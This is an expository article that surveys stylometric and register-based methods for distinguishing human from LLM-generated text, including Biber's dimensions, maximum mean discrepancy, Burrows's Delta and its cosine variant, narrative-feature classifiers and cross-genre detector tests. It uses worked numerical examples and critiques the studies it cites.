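A model's average score can hide large differences between individual texts. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 failed completely on some passages, and these continuations all had extreme scores of around −30 on the first dimension. Differences between models can also depend on genre. On the first two dimensions, the chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo differed from the text-completion version mainly in fiction and hardly at all in news and academic prose. The completion version had also been instruction-tuned, so this wasn't a comparison with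 a base model.

The shifts were much larger in Czech. Claude 3 Opus had the best Czech score, close to 40, and hardly any model scored worse than that in English. Part of the gap comes from the formula, because the Czech data has more texts and eight dimensions instead of six. Shifts of the same relative size on every dimension would therefore give a Czech score about a third higher. Adjusting for this would lower the best Czech score to about 30, still far above Llama's result in English.

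The two rankings also cover different models. Neither davinci-002 nor either version of Llama 3.1 produced usable Czech, so the Czech results lack the models that did best in English. The larger shifts may therefore be due as much to the lack of a working base model as to the language.

### System prompts and temperature

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's text. The Prague researchers normally used a short one that asked for a continuation "in the same manner and style". They also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with a much longer one, a leaked copy of ChatGPT's own system prompt. In English, the longer prompt made the model's style closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style under the short prompt. The shift was fairly uniform across genres.

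In Czech, GPT-3.5 Turbo with the long prompt ranked in the best quarter of the models, while in English it ranked near the bottom. The prompts also differed in more than their description of the assistant. ChatGPT's prompt contains no request to continue a text, so Milička and colleagues added a brief one after each passage. They report that placing the request before the passage led to many refusals and about half the intended amount of text. Some of the difference in style could come from the position or wording of this request.

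A model's average style under one prompt is therefore a poor guide for detecting the text users will submit. Text from an app with its own system prompt may differ noticeably from text that a researcher got from the same model with a one-line instruction.

Temperature had no systematic effect on the dimension scores in either language, and a model usually had similar profiles at temperatures 0 and 1. One exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode, which imitated the English texts very well at 1 but was the second worst of all at 0. Some models repeated one sentence or paragraph endlessly in Czech at 0, and the researchers left these out, so the Czech results understate how much temperature can matter.

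The most recent models in the published results, such as GPT-4.5, are from the first half of 2025. Milička and colleagues planned to add GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The Czech National Corpus' public website, *Interpretable benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, shows every text's score for a chosen model and dimension, so readers can check whether a high average reflects a small shift in most texts or a complete failure in a few.

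### A distance that also reflects variety

An average shift can be zero even when a model writes very differently from people. If it made half the texts more narrative and half less narrative by the same amount, the changes would cancel out. Nieth and colleagues (May 2026) avoid this problem by using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares whole collections of texts instead of their averages.

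They describe each text by its standardised rates for all 67 Biber features. For any two texts, they calculate the distance *d* between these profiles and convert it to a similarity, exp(−d²/2σ²). The similarity is 1 for identical profiles and falls towards 0 as they grow apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls, and the researchers base it on the median distance between texts in the register. Then

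MMD² = average similarity among human texts + average similarity among machine texts − 2 × average similarity between human and machine texts.

If the human and machine texts had the same distribution of features, the average similarity within each group and between the two groups would be about equal, and MMD² would be near 0. If instead the average similarity is 0.60 among human texts, 0.70 among machine texts and 0.55 between the two groups, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.20. MMD² would also be above 0 if the machine texts had the same average feature values as the human texts but varied less.

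The researchers tested seven instruction-tuned open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters in five registers: conversation, introductions to research papers, how-to articles, short fiction and news. Two random samples of 600 human texts were rarely more than about 0.0025 apart. Every model's texts were farther than that from the human texts in every register.

Qwen models came closest to human writing in conversation, fiction and news, and Apertus 70B came closest in research papers and how-to articles. Larger models weren't consistently more human-like. Models from the same family tended to have similar profiles, even when their sizes were very different.

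The models imitated conversation much less closely than how-to articles, relative to the human baseline. The size of that difference is uncertain, because σ and the standardisation differ between registers, and Nieth and colleagues treat distances as comparable only within one register. A plausible reason for the difference is that the human conversations are transcripts of spontaneous speech, while the models have to imitate unplanned, unedited speech in writing.

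Giving the models one to three human texts from the same register usually made their output only slightly more like human writing. The main exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which came much closer to human fiction and news when given examples. In conversation, it did better with one example than with two or three. None of the models reached the human range, so adding a few samples to a prompt does not reliably remove the differences. Base models might have done better, but this test didn't include them.

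MMD measures the size of a difference but not its direction, so Nieth and colleagues also scored the texts on Biber's dimensions. In conversation, all seven models produced less involved text than people did. In research papers, all except Apertus tended to produce more narrative text than people did, whereas Berber Sardinha had found GPT's texts less narrative than human ones, including in academic writing. He used an older model and a generic prompt, while Nieth and colleagues gave each model the abstract of a real paper. Either difference could explain the disagreement, so anyone claiming that "AI text is less narrative" needs to specify the register, the model and the prompt.

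Nieth and colleagues also found that a classifier trained on all five registers together was less accurate than one trained on a single register, which is another reason to train a detector for student essays on student essays.

### Are Biber's dimensions out of date?

Biber's written texts were mostly British publications from 1961, and his study included no email, blogs or chat. English has changed since then, and features that once tended to occur together may no longer do so, in which case adding up their frequencies gives a score without a clear meaning.

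In *25 years later*, Berber Sardinha tested the dimensions on webpages, blogs, emails, tweets and Facebook messages. These online registers had a lot in common with older ones but also some characteristics of their own. The dimensions were therefore still informative for online text, although they may not capture everything new about it.

This objection applies least to the comparison between involved and informational text. The textbook study derived its main dimension from texts published between 1996 and 2021, and Dentella and colleagues derived theirs from a collection that was half machine-generated. Both found a dimension similar to Biber's first, and on both, ChatGPT's text was denser or more impersonal than the human text. The evidence on persuasion and abstraction is weaker because it relies mainly on the 1988 groupings.

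Old averages are also less of a problem when the corpora are matched. If contractions have become twice as common since the 1960s, human and machine texts will both score higher than Biber's texts did, but the difference between them won't change, because the program subtracts the same average from both.

The old standard deviations matter more, because they determine how much each feature counts towards the score. Suppose a construction was so rare in the reference corpus that its standard deviation was only 0.5 per 1,000 words. One extra occurrence in a 500-word text raises the rate by 2 per 1,000 and the dimension score by 4 points, more than all four features together contributed in the example at the start of this section. If people now use the construction more freely, its rate will vary more from text to text and it should count for less. Standardising against a recent human corpus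 fixes this. Nieth and colleagues do this for their distance measure, using human texts from the same register.

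## Stylistic distance between authors and models

Biber designed his dimensions to compare registers, so they can show that a text is too formal for its situation but reveal little about who wrote it. Stylometry measures style by counting, and scholars mostly use it to investigate who wrote disputed or anonymous texts. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026), for example, compares the novel with works by several candidate authors. A researcher can use the same method on machine text by adding a language model to the list of candidates.

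### Why stylometry counts very common words

Most stylometric studies count the 100 to 1,000 most frequent words in a collection. The top of that list consists almost entirely of function words, such as *the*, *of* and *and*. A 3,000-word text contains roughly 180 examples of *the*, so the rate of *the* is much more stable than that of a rare word like *tapestry*. Function words also depend less on topic. An essay about taxes and one about whales use different nouns but can use *of* at the same rate. Writers rarely notice how often they use function words, so the habit is hard to disguise.

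*Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) points out that a name such as *Oliver* will differ greatly in frequency between texts without being relevant to authorship. Even function words depend partly on content. A story told by one of its characters will contain more *I* than one told by an outside narrator, whoever wrote it. Researchers therefore still need to compare texts of the same kind.

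### Burrows's Delta

The most widely used measure is Delta, which John Burrows published in 2002. It first standardises each word's rate against the comparison texts, as multidimensional analysis does for grammatical features. If *z* is the standardised rate and *n* the number of words, the distance between texts A and B is

Δ(A, B) = (|z₁(A) − z₁(B)| + … + |zₙ(A) − zₙ(B)|) / n.

Delta is therefore the average difference between the two texts over all the words, ignoring sign.

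Here is an invented example with three words.

| | *the* | *of* | *I* | Delta from the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed text | 0.5 | 1.2 | −1.0 | |
| Human profile | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Machine profile | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0.2 |

The text differs from the human profile by 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6, which average 1.0. It differs from the machine profile by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which average 0.2. Delta therefore attributes the text to the machine.

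This result shows only that the machine is the nearer of the two candidates. Delta always produces a nearest candidate, even if the real author isn't among those tested. Candidates can also resemble each other for reasons other than authorship. In the study of Luke, Acts came out closest to Luke's gospel when the researchers removed the gospels of Matthew and Mark, which share material with Luke.

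The same study converts distances into probabilities by giving each candidate a weight of exp(−cΔ) and dividing each weight by the sum of the weights. In the example above, the machine's probability is 69% if the constant *c* is 1 and 98% if it is 5. A user would have to choose *c* by testing it on texts of known authorship before relying on either figure.

### The cosine variant

Classic Delta depends on both the size and the pattern of deviations from the average, while the cosine variant depends only on the pattern. The cosine variant treats each text's list of standardised rates as a vector and calculates the distance between two texts as 1 − cos(angle), using the angle between their vectors. The distance is 0 for texts with the same pattern of deviations and 2 for texts with opposite patterns.

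Suppose a second text scores 0.1, 0.25 and −0.175 on the three words, exactly a quarter of the machine profile's values. Classic Delta puts the text closer to the human profile (0.28) than to the machine profile (0.53) because its deviations are small. Its cosine distance is 0 from the machine profile and 1.22 from the human one, so this measure attributes the text to the machine instead.

In literary studies the cosine variant usually works better. *Outliers or Key Profiles?* (2016) reports that it also avoids the drop in performance that other variants show with very many words. *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution* (Evert, Proisl and colleagues, 2017) traces the improvement to ignoring the overall size of the deviations. It concludes that the information about an author lies in the pattern of deviations across many words, much less in their size or in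 a few particular words.

### Short stories and Russian diaries

*Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing* (O'Sullivan, 2025) applied classic Delta with the 100 most frequent words to stories about a person who falls in love with an artificial human. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, wrote 250 of the stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together wrote 80, and Llama 3 70B wrote 50. Stories by the same model formed tight clusters, while the human stories were much more scattered. GPT-4's stories were more alike than GPT-3.5's, a few of which fell among the human stories.

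O'Sullivan presents these results as diagrams and gives no error rate, so it is unclear how many individual stories Delta would misclassify. The human writers had to produce only 150 to 500 words, which is too few to give stable rates for any but the most common words. O'Sullivan also rejects stylometry as the sole basis for accusing a student.

Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya tested Delta on harder cases, including models trained to imitate a particular writer. They assembled eleven sets of 500 Russian diary entries. Humans wrote three of the sets: one came from the writer Mikhail Prishvin, one from 20 random authors, and one from the work diaries of more than 100 people. GPT-3.5 and three other models produced four more by imitating Prishvin after seeing two of his entries. The last four came from versions of Mistral 7B that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on the human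 diaries.

They then grouped the sets by distance and compared the groups with the true categories (human, prompted, and two kinds of fine-tuning). They measured the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random grouping.

| Method | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| Cosine Delta, three-word sequences | 0.70 |
| Classic Delta, single words | 0.53 |
| Fine-tuned neural classifier | 0.28 |
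| Cosine Delta, single words | 0.12 |

Classic Delta failed to separate one imitation of Prishvin by a fine-tuned model from real diaries. Using three-word sequences and cosine distance separated all the machine-written sets from the human ones, and the only mistake was grouping that imitation with the sets produced by prompting. Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya think models have difficulty consistently reproducing sequences of connecting words, such as the Russian for "about the fact that".

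The scores are weak evidence for ranking the methods. The researchers cut each set to 6,000 tokens, and all four scores are possible with eleven items in four categories. If that was the setup, 0.70 means that one item of the eleven was misplaced, and a different choice of diaries could easily change the order. The poor result for cosine distance with single words also contradicts the literary studies. A second test, on a Russian benchmark with 13 models, also pooled each source into a single item, so neither test shows how well Delta would classify one diary entry.

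### ChatGPT imitating Dickens and Twain

Gabi Kirilloff, Claudia Carroll and colleagues asked GPT to write in the style of ten nineteenth-century authors: Austen, Charlotte Brontë, Gaskell, Dickens, Stoker, Alcott, Twain, Chesnutt, Hopkins and Griggs. According to *ChatGPT struggles to imitate famous authors*, an article from their university, WashU, they trained classifiers on 207 features, such as sentence length and word frequency. The best classifier was 99% accurate at separating real passages from imitations in a collection of more than 40,000 texts.

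The classifier mistook imitations of Twain for his own writing far more often than it made this error with any other author. Kirilloff and Carroll suggest that this is because most online text associated with Twain is by Twain, whereas text associated with Austen or Dickens includes a great deal of fan fiction and reviews. They had not yet tested this theory.

The experiment shows that GPT was bad at passing for these authors, but part of the reason may be that it writes modern English. A living novelist imitating Dickens might also fail. Without human imitations for comparison, the 99% result doesn't show which differences are specific to machines.

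*Beyond the surface* (Mikros, 2025) offers some evidence that the model's own style also matters. Mikros compared 45 GPT-4o texts with writing by Ernest Hemingway and Mary Shelley, measuring cosine distances over the 1,000 most frequent words. Giving the model examples of the author's prose brought its imitations closer to the original, but they still overlapped considerably with GPT-4o's ordinary output.

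### One machine style or one per model

Researchers disagree about whether there is a general machine style or each model has its own. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) argue for a general style in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*. They compared about 5,000 human texts with 40,000 by eight open models, in five kinds of writing from Wikipedia articles to Reddit stories. A simple classifier with 14 features was over 90% accurate for each kind of writing and for every model except GPT-OSS 120B, for which it was 79% accurate.

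Lexical diversity and entropy, which measures how evenly words are distributed in a text, were important for almost every model and kind of writing. Machine texts averaged two standard deviations above human ones in diversity and one above in entropy. Length alone can't explain both differences, because longer texts normally have higher entropy but no greater diversity. Most other features varied in importance.

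This common style appears in text that a model writes from scratch. Shan and colleagues also had three models edit human texts, producing 273,420 edited versions. Editing raised lexical diversity slightly but lowered entropy, so edited texts don't simply fall halfway between human and machine texts.

The linguist Karolina Rudnicka argues that each model has an idiolect, a person's individual way of using a language. In Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*, she describes applying Delta to several hundred short texts about diabetes written by ChatGPT and Gemini.

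| Random 10% sample | Delta from all ChatGPT texts | Delta from all Gemini texts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.92 | 1.49 |
| Gemini | 1.45 | 0.84 |

Each sample was clearly closer to its own model. The comparison is slightly biased because each sample was also part of its model's full set. Removing the overlap would raise the distances from 0.92 to about 1.02 and from 0.84 to about 0.93, which is still far below the distances to the other model.

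A more serious limitation is that all the texts were about one subject. Rudnicka's word list included *glucose* and *sugar*, and ChatGPT used *glucose* more than twice as often as *sugar*, while Gemini did the reverse. This is a real difference in style, but it wouldn't help identify which model wrote an essay on the French Revolution. The data also contain no human texts, so they can't show whether the two models differ as much as two people do.

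*Beyond "AI Language"* (Rudnicka and Juzek, 2026) compares essays by six models, mostly from 2024, with essays that six newer models wrote from the same prompts. The topics were climate, global warming, maths anxiety and health misinformation. Among the newer models, the rate of contractions such as *don't* ranged from about 1.2 to over 30 per 1,000 words, so an average for "AI text" would describe none of them well. The 2024 and 2026 groups also differed in overall style, which suggests that models from the same period share some stylistic features.

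Both claims can be true, because models can share some habits and differ in others. Suppose the average human score is 0 on each of two words. Model A scores 1.5 and 0.5, and Model B scores 1.5 and −0.5. Each model has a Delta of 1.0 from the human average but only 0.5 from the other model. Both models differ from people by the same amount and in the same direction on the first word, so only the second word separates them from each other. Similarly, most real models shift in the same direction on Biber's dimensions, but by different amounts.

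The term "idiolect" may still suggest more stability than models have. A person's idiolect persists across topics and situations, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's style shifted considerably with a different system prompt. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* calls models' styles "aidiolects" and attributes them to the default personas of ChatGPT and Gemini. Limiting the claim to default personas is safer, because a user who asks for no contractions could remove one of the clearest differences that Rudnicka and Juzek found.

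### Whether people vary more than models

O'Sullivan's scattered human stories suggest that people vary more in style than models do. Zanotto and Aroyehun (2025), in *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts Generated by Humans*, tested this on the same RAID texts that Rallapalli and colleagues used. They described each text by ten features, including text length, sentence length and type-token ratio. For each group of texts, they calculated the average profile and every text's distance from it. The standard deviation of those distances, their measure of variability, was higher for people than for models.

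The standard deviation of the distances is an odd measure of variety. It would be 0 if every text in a group were exactly 5 units from the average, even if the texts lay in many different directions and so varied a lot. The average distance would have been a better choice. Unless the features were standardised first, text length could also dominate the result, because it runs into the hundreds while the type-token ratio can't exceed 1.

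A simpler check is to calculate standard deviations from the published standard errors, since each source has 13,371 texts. The standard deviation of text length was about 320 words for human texts and about 90 for GPT-4. For sentence length, it was about 15 words for human texts and 4 to 6 for GPT-4. Human texts therefore varied more than GPT-4's on both features, but sentence length varied even more when GPT-2 always chose its most likely next word. The standard deviation was then over 100 words, presumably because GPT-2 sometimes repeated itself without ever ending the sentence.

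Zanotto and Aroyehun also used style embeddings, in which a neural network converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts in similar styles. On this measure, the chat models varied about as much as people, and the other models varied less. Whether people vary more than models therefore depends on the measure.

### Comparing a crowd with one model

Even a good measure of variety can mislead if the human texts come from many people and the machine texts come from one model. Suppose each person's texts have a standard deviation of 1 around that person's average, and the averages have a standard deviation of 1.5. All the human texts together will have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1.5²), or about 1.8. A model with a standard deviation of 1 would look much more uniform than people, even though it varied as much as each person did.

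Rudnicka noticed this problem in her own work when she realised she was comparing a single voice with many. Zanotto and Aroyehun can't separate the two kinds of human variation, because RAID doesn't identify the human authors. Their interpretation, that people vary more because of individual style, is plausible but untested in these data. The prompt adds to the imbalance, since each of O'Sullivan's human writers brought a different mood and background to the task, while the models received the same two prompts repeatedly.

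Comparing many people with one model is appropriate for a teacher who receives 30 student essays on one topic and needs to know how 30 human essays differ from 30 by the same chatbot. It is a poor test of whether a model can vary its style as much as a person can, which would require many texts by each of several people and varied prompts for the model. In the study of New York Times journalists, which did compare individuals, the journalists generally differed more from one another than from base models.

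### Plot and theme

Human and machine writing also differ in more than style. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) tested whether a classifier could recognise machine fiction from its plot and themes alone. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave the prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Together with the originals, this made 61,608 stories, averaging almost 5,000 words each.

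GPT-5.1 summarised 600 other stories as structured notes on elements such as characters, events and setting. It then compared them and proposed questions that might separate the sources, such as how often a story jumps in time. Gemini 3 Flash answered the resulting 304 questions for every story in the main collection, and a check of 240 answers showed good agreement with human readers. The researchers excluded 47 questions about style and trained classifiers on the other 257.

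The scores below come from 8,262 stories that the classifiers hadn't seen in training. They are macro-F1 scores, the average of the F1 scores for each source.

| Features | Human or machine | Which of six sources |
|---|---|---|
| 257 narrative questions | 93.2% | 68.4% |
| 39 style questions | 85.8% | 60.4% |
| All 304 questions | 96.0% | 77.3% |
| 144 stylometric counts | 99.8% | 99.6% |

The narrative questions did better than the style questions, which record a model's general impressions of the prose. This doesn't mean that plot reveals more than style, because direct counts of stylistic features such as letter sequences and parts of speech were almost perfect, even at telling the five models apart.

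Some of the narrative differences are large. Narrators stated the theme outright in 77% of machine stories and 52% of human ones, and 79% of machine stories had no subplot, compared with 57% of human ones. Human stories jumped around in time more and named real books and authors about twice as often. On these features, too, the models were closer to one another than to people, with an average distance of 4.3 between two models' profiles and 6.6 between a model's profile and the human one.

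The human stories came from published anthologies, so some of these differences may distinguish professional writing from a model's first draft. An amateur might also explain the theme and leave out subplots. The inferred prompts also affect the comparison, because a short premise leaves out most of what makes a plot complicated. An author who planned a story in detail before asking a model to write it would probably get a less tidy story.

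Russell and colleagues expect narrative features to outlast stylistic ones because they are harder to edit away. They cite work by Chakrabarty and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model to write like human authors cut the detection rate from 97% to 3%. In their test, Gemini rewrote 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, overwritten passages and similar faults, and the narrative classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. However, the rewriting left the plots alone, so the test doesn't show how the classifier would score if someone revised those too.

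Style and content are not always easy to separate. Machine stories conveyed emotion through physical sensations, such as a tightening chest, in 81% of cases, compared with 38% for human stories. Russell and colleagues count this as a narrative choice, but an editor could change many such passages by rewriting a sentence. Adding a subplot would change what happens in the story, and telling it out of order would change when the reader learns what happens. If a person devised the plot and a model wrote the prose, a classifier based on plot might label the story human, while Delta might attribute it to the model.

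## What detectors rely on and whether it carries over

In *StoryScope*, counts of stylistic features separated machine stories from human ones almost perfectly. This result doesn't show which features the classifier relied on, or whether text from next year's models will have them. A common view is that detectors rely mainly on vocabulary, which can mean three things: marker words such as *delve*, lexical richness regardless of which words a text contains, or the frequencies of all words, including *the* and *of*.

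Marker words, type-token ratio and function-word rates are separate signals, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. If an editor replaces every *delve* with *examine*, the marker disappears, but the type-token ratio stays the same unless the text already contained *examine*. A text with no marker words can still use *of* unusually often or rarely.

### The argument for detection by vocabulary

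The case for identifying machine text by its vocabulary rests on four claims.

1. Language models overuse certain words.
2. Classifiers use these words to recognise machine text.
3. The pattern holds for new models and new genres.
4. Few people write that way.

There is strong evidence that LLMs overuse certain words, although the words change. How many people also write that way depends on whose writing the detector is used on. Whether a classifier can detect LLM text from vocabulary and whether it still works on new models and genres need separate tests, because a classifier can do very well on familiar data and still fail on anything else.

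### Words without their order

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how much information word choice carries by itself. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, and collected 11,000 responses from each. They trained a neural classifier on 10,000 responses per model and tested whether it could identify the source of the rest, then repeated this with parts of the information removed.

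| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete responses | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 20% |

Most of the signal therefore remains without grammar or word order. A much simpler classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs reached 85.5%. The models differed even in their use of very common words. Claude used *the*, *and*, *to* and *of* less than the others.

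Some of the other differences would not help a teacher. ChatGPT often began with *certainly*, and Claude with phrases like *based on the text*. The first word piece of a response was enough for about 50% accuracy. Chatbots use these openings when answering a request, and a student would delete them before submitting an essay.

Exact wording isn't essential either. A classifier was still right 91.4% of the time after GPT-4o mini had paraphrased the responses, and 91.8% of the time after they were translated into Chinese. The rewritten texts therefore keep traces of their source, but the researchers trained new classifiers on them, so a detector trained on the originals might not recognise them.

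Sun and colleagues compared models with one another, not with people. The best comparison of human and machine essays is still Schmalz and Tack's test, in which GPTZero's list did far worse than a classifier that used every word. So classifiers use vocabulary, but they get much more from the whole distribution of words than from the well-known markers.

That distribution can change whenever a developer changes the training data. When Sun and colleagues trained two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

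Newer models may also be harder to tell apart. Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026), in *Beyond Via*, used similar classifiers on 2,000 research abstracts from 2022 that LLMs had revised. One classifier identified the right model out of four 78.6% of the time for older versions of GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude, but only 63.0% for newer ones. The newer versions generally kept more of the original wording, so their revisions had more human text in common. The lower accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models' own styles have converged.

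### What experienced readers notice

People can also detect machine text and explain their decisions. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had readers judge 300 articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles.

Four readers who rarely or never used LLMs for writing judged the first 60 articles. They did about as well as guessing, catching 57% of the machine articles and wrongly flagging 52% of the human ones. Five readers who often used LLMs for writing judged all 300. Their majority vote missed one machine article, by o1-pro, and flagged none of the 150 human articles, although with a sample of that size the true rate of false flags could still be as high as 2%. Individually, these five readers wrongly flagged between 1% and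 12% of the human articles.

The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25% and originality in 24%. The inexperienced readers also looked at vocabulary, but they treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words the models overused.

Knowledge of AI vocabulary didn't always carry over from one model to another. The expert who concentrated most on vocabulary caught 97% of GPT-4o's articles and flagged no human ones, but caught only 80% of Claude's articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in that set. Three other experts who had never used Claude caught at least 97% of its articles, so familiarity with the words it tends to use wasn't necessary. When the researchers told o1-pro to avoid typical signs of AI writing, the experts mentioned vocabulary less, but their majority vote was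 still right about every article.

An expert's explanation doesn't prove what caused the decision, since a reader may sense that something is wrong and then look for a word to justify it. But experts also cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations for human articles they wrongly flagged, usually because the author had used a word like *crucial*. Relying on marker words can therefore lead experts to misclassify human writing, just as it can with automated word lists.

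### Marker words fade while other changes continue

In research papers, marker words and vocabulary richness can move in different directions. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction. Marker words spiked around 2024 and then faded, as they did in the psychology students' reports, while the overall vocabulary became more varied.

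However, richness isn't a safe substitute. Kosch and colleagues found that the papers' words were already getting longer and their prose denser before their authors could have used an LLM. A detector that treated recent academic style as machine style would sometimes be picking up a change that began with human writers.

*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) links the fading of older markers to new models. In abstracts from 2018 to 2026, the expressions that have become rarer, such as the Korean for "important role" and "is expected to contribute", are the ones that GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, produced most. The expressions still spreading are typical of 2026 models, including Claude Sonnet 5. The paper treats this as consistent with authors switching to newer models, but not as proof. It recommends publishing full frequency tables instead of word lists, so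 that others can work out new markers as models change.

Models from the same period also differ. In the revised abstracts that Geng and colleagues studied, the newer models had stopped using *delve* and *intricate*, but all the models except GPT-5 nano still strongly favoured *furthermore*. A detector that relied on *furthermore* would have worked for most of the models but missed text from GPT-5 nano.

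### 284 features, 30 models and 10 genres

*A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar et al., June 2026) is the broadest test of whether linguistic features carry over. It covers 284 features in 11 areas, including parts of speech, emotion words, readability and lexical richness. The texts came from MAGE, a public collection for testing detectors, and range from Yelp reviews to scientific writing. Each model had continued the first 30 words of a human text. Most of the 30 models were old, but the researchers added three newer ones, including GLM-5.2, and ran a separate test on four new genres with GPT-4 and GPT-5.6-sol.

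The classifiers were linear support vector machines, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cutoff. The table shows the results of all eight tests, averaged across classifiers where a test involved several.

| Test | Macro F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar data, one classifier for everything | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Familiar data, one classifier per genre | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Familiar data, one classifier per model family | 0.74 | 0.99 |
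| Familiar data, one classifier per genre and model | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Unfamiliar genre | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Unfamiliar model family | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| New genres, with GPT-4 and GPT-5.6-sol | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Unfamiliar genre and model family together | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The drop from 0.83 on familiar data to 0.81 on new genres and models is small. Longformer, a neural detector, fell much further, from 0.91 to 0.70. But the 0.81 is an average, and scores varied widely by genre. For news, macro F1 was 0.98 with GPT-4 and 0.99 with GPT-5.6-sol. For dialogue, it was 0.49 and 0.44, which is no better than guessing. Across all four genres, GPT-5.6-sol was somewhat harder to detect than GPT-4 (0.78 against 0.83).

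The drop to 0.60 in the last row mostly reflects the make-up of the test sets. The test on new genres had about equal numbers of human and machine texts. In the last test, each set contained all the human texts in a genre but machine texts from only one model family, so roughly 87% of the texts were human. As with the RAID texts, an imbalance like this lowers the F1 score for the rarer group, here the machine texts.

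Average recall doesn't depend on these proportions. It is the average of the share of human texts and the share of machine texts that the classifier labels correctly, and it was 0.81 in both tests. Combined with the published accuracy of 69%, this implies that the classifiers in the last test caught about 97% of machine texts and wrongly flagged about 35% of human ones. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, the same error rates would give a macro F1 of about 0.80.

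A false positive rate of 35% is still unusable. The AUROC of 0.95 shows that the classifiers ranked the texts well, so their main problem was the cutoff. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spreads, both error rates would be about 12% with a cutoff chosen for the new data. Choosing it would require texts of known authorship in the new genre, and a teacher with a new kind of assignment may not have any.

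### What the richness measures counted

To find out which features mattered, El Attar and colleagues removed one group of features at a time and retrained the classifiers. Without lexical richness, macro F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.69 on familiar data and from 0.81 to 0.58 on new genres and models. Removing any other group changed either score by at most 0.03. With lexical richness alone, the classifier reached 0.89 on the new genres and models, better than with all 284 features.

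Removing richness, by far the most useful area, also lowered the score for every unfamiliar model family, by 3 to 18 points. Removing the part-of-speech features or the measures of compressibility and entropy lowered the score for every family too, by one or two points. These detailed results don't support the paper's description of richness as the only area with this consistent effect.

Particular words carried over less well. The researchers also tested FastText, a classifier that learns from the words and word pairs themselves, and its macro F1 fell from 0.74 on familiar data to 0.61 on new genres and models. This fits with the fading of marker words and suggests that the variety of a text's vocabulary may be a more lasting signal than the particular words it contains.

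The richness result has a serious weakness, though. One of the three measures is the plain type-token ratio, which depends on text length. Another is lexical density, the share of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The third counts the words in a text that occur nowhere else in the training or test set. That count depends on which other texts are in the set, so a teacher with one essay can't calculate it.

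The count may also favour human texts because of how the collection was built. In some genres, the training set has more than eight machine texts for every human one. If several models continue the same story about a lighthouse keeper called Ingrid, *Ingrid* and *lighthouse* will appear in several machine texts and won't count as unique in any of them. A rare word that only the human author used will still count. Some of this difference is real, because people bring in details that models don't, but some of it comes from having many machine versions of each topic.

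An essay's count also depends on the size of the set, because a word that occurs once in 5,000 texts might occur 50 times in 300,000. A cutoff from the training data could therefore be wrong for a test set of a different size, even when the genres and models are familiar. The published results only cover the three measures together, so they don't show how well each works by itself.

### High scores that hide false positives

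Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*. They started with 38 linguistic features and kept the best 30 for each of two benchmarks from 2025 detection competitions, PAN CLEF and COLING. They trained four kinds of classifier on each benchmark and tested them on both. The table below gives F1 scores for machine text, in percent. The last row, calculated from the published numbers of texts, is the score a detector would get by labelling every text machine-written.

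| Training data | Classifier | PAN CLEF | COLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAN CLEF | Support vector machine | 97.3 | 76.6 |
| PAN CLEF | XGBoost | 96.9 | 67.2 |
| PAN CLEF | Random forest | 95.8 | 74.9 |
| PAN CLEF | Logistic regression | 95.5 | 76.5 |
| COLING | Support vector machine | 78.1 | 76.8 |
| COLING | XGBoost | 78.6 | 78.5 |
| COLING | Random forest | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| COLING | Logistic regression | 82.8 | 75.5 |
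| None | Everything labelled machine-written | 78.4 | 77.1 |

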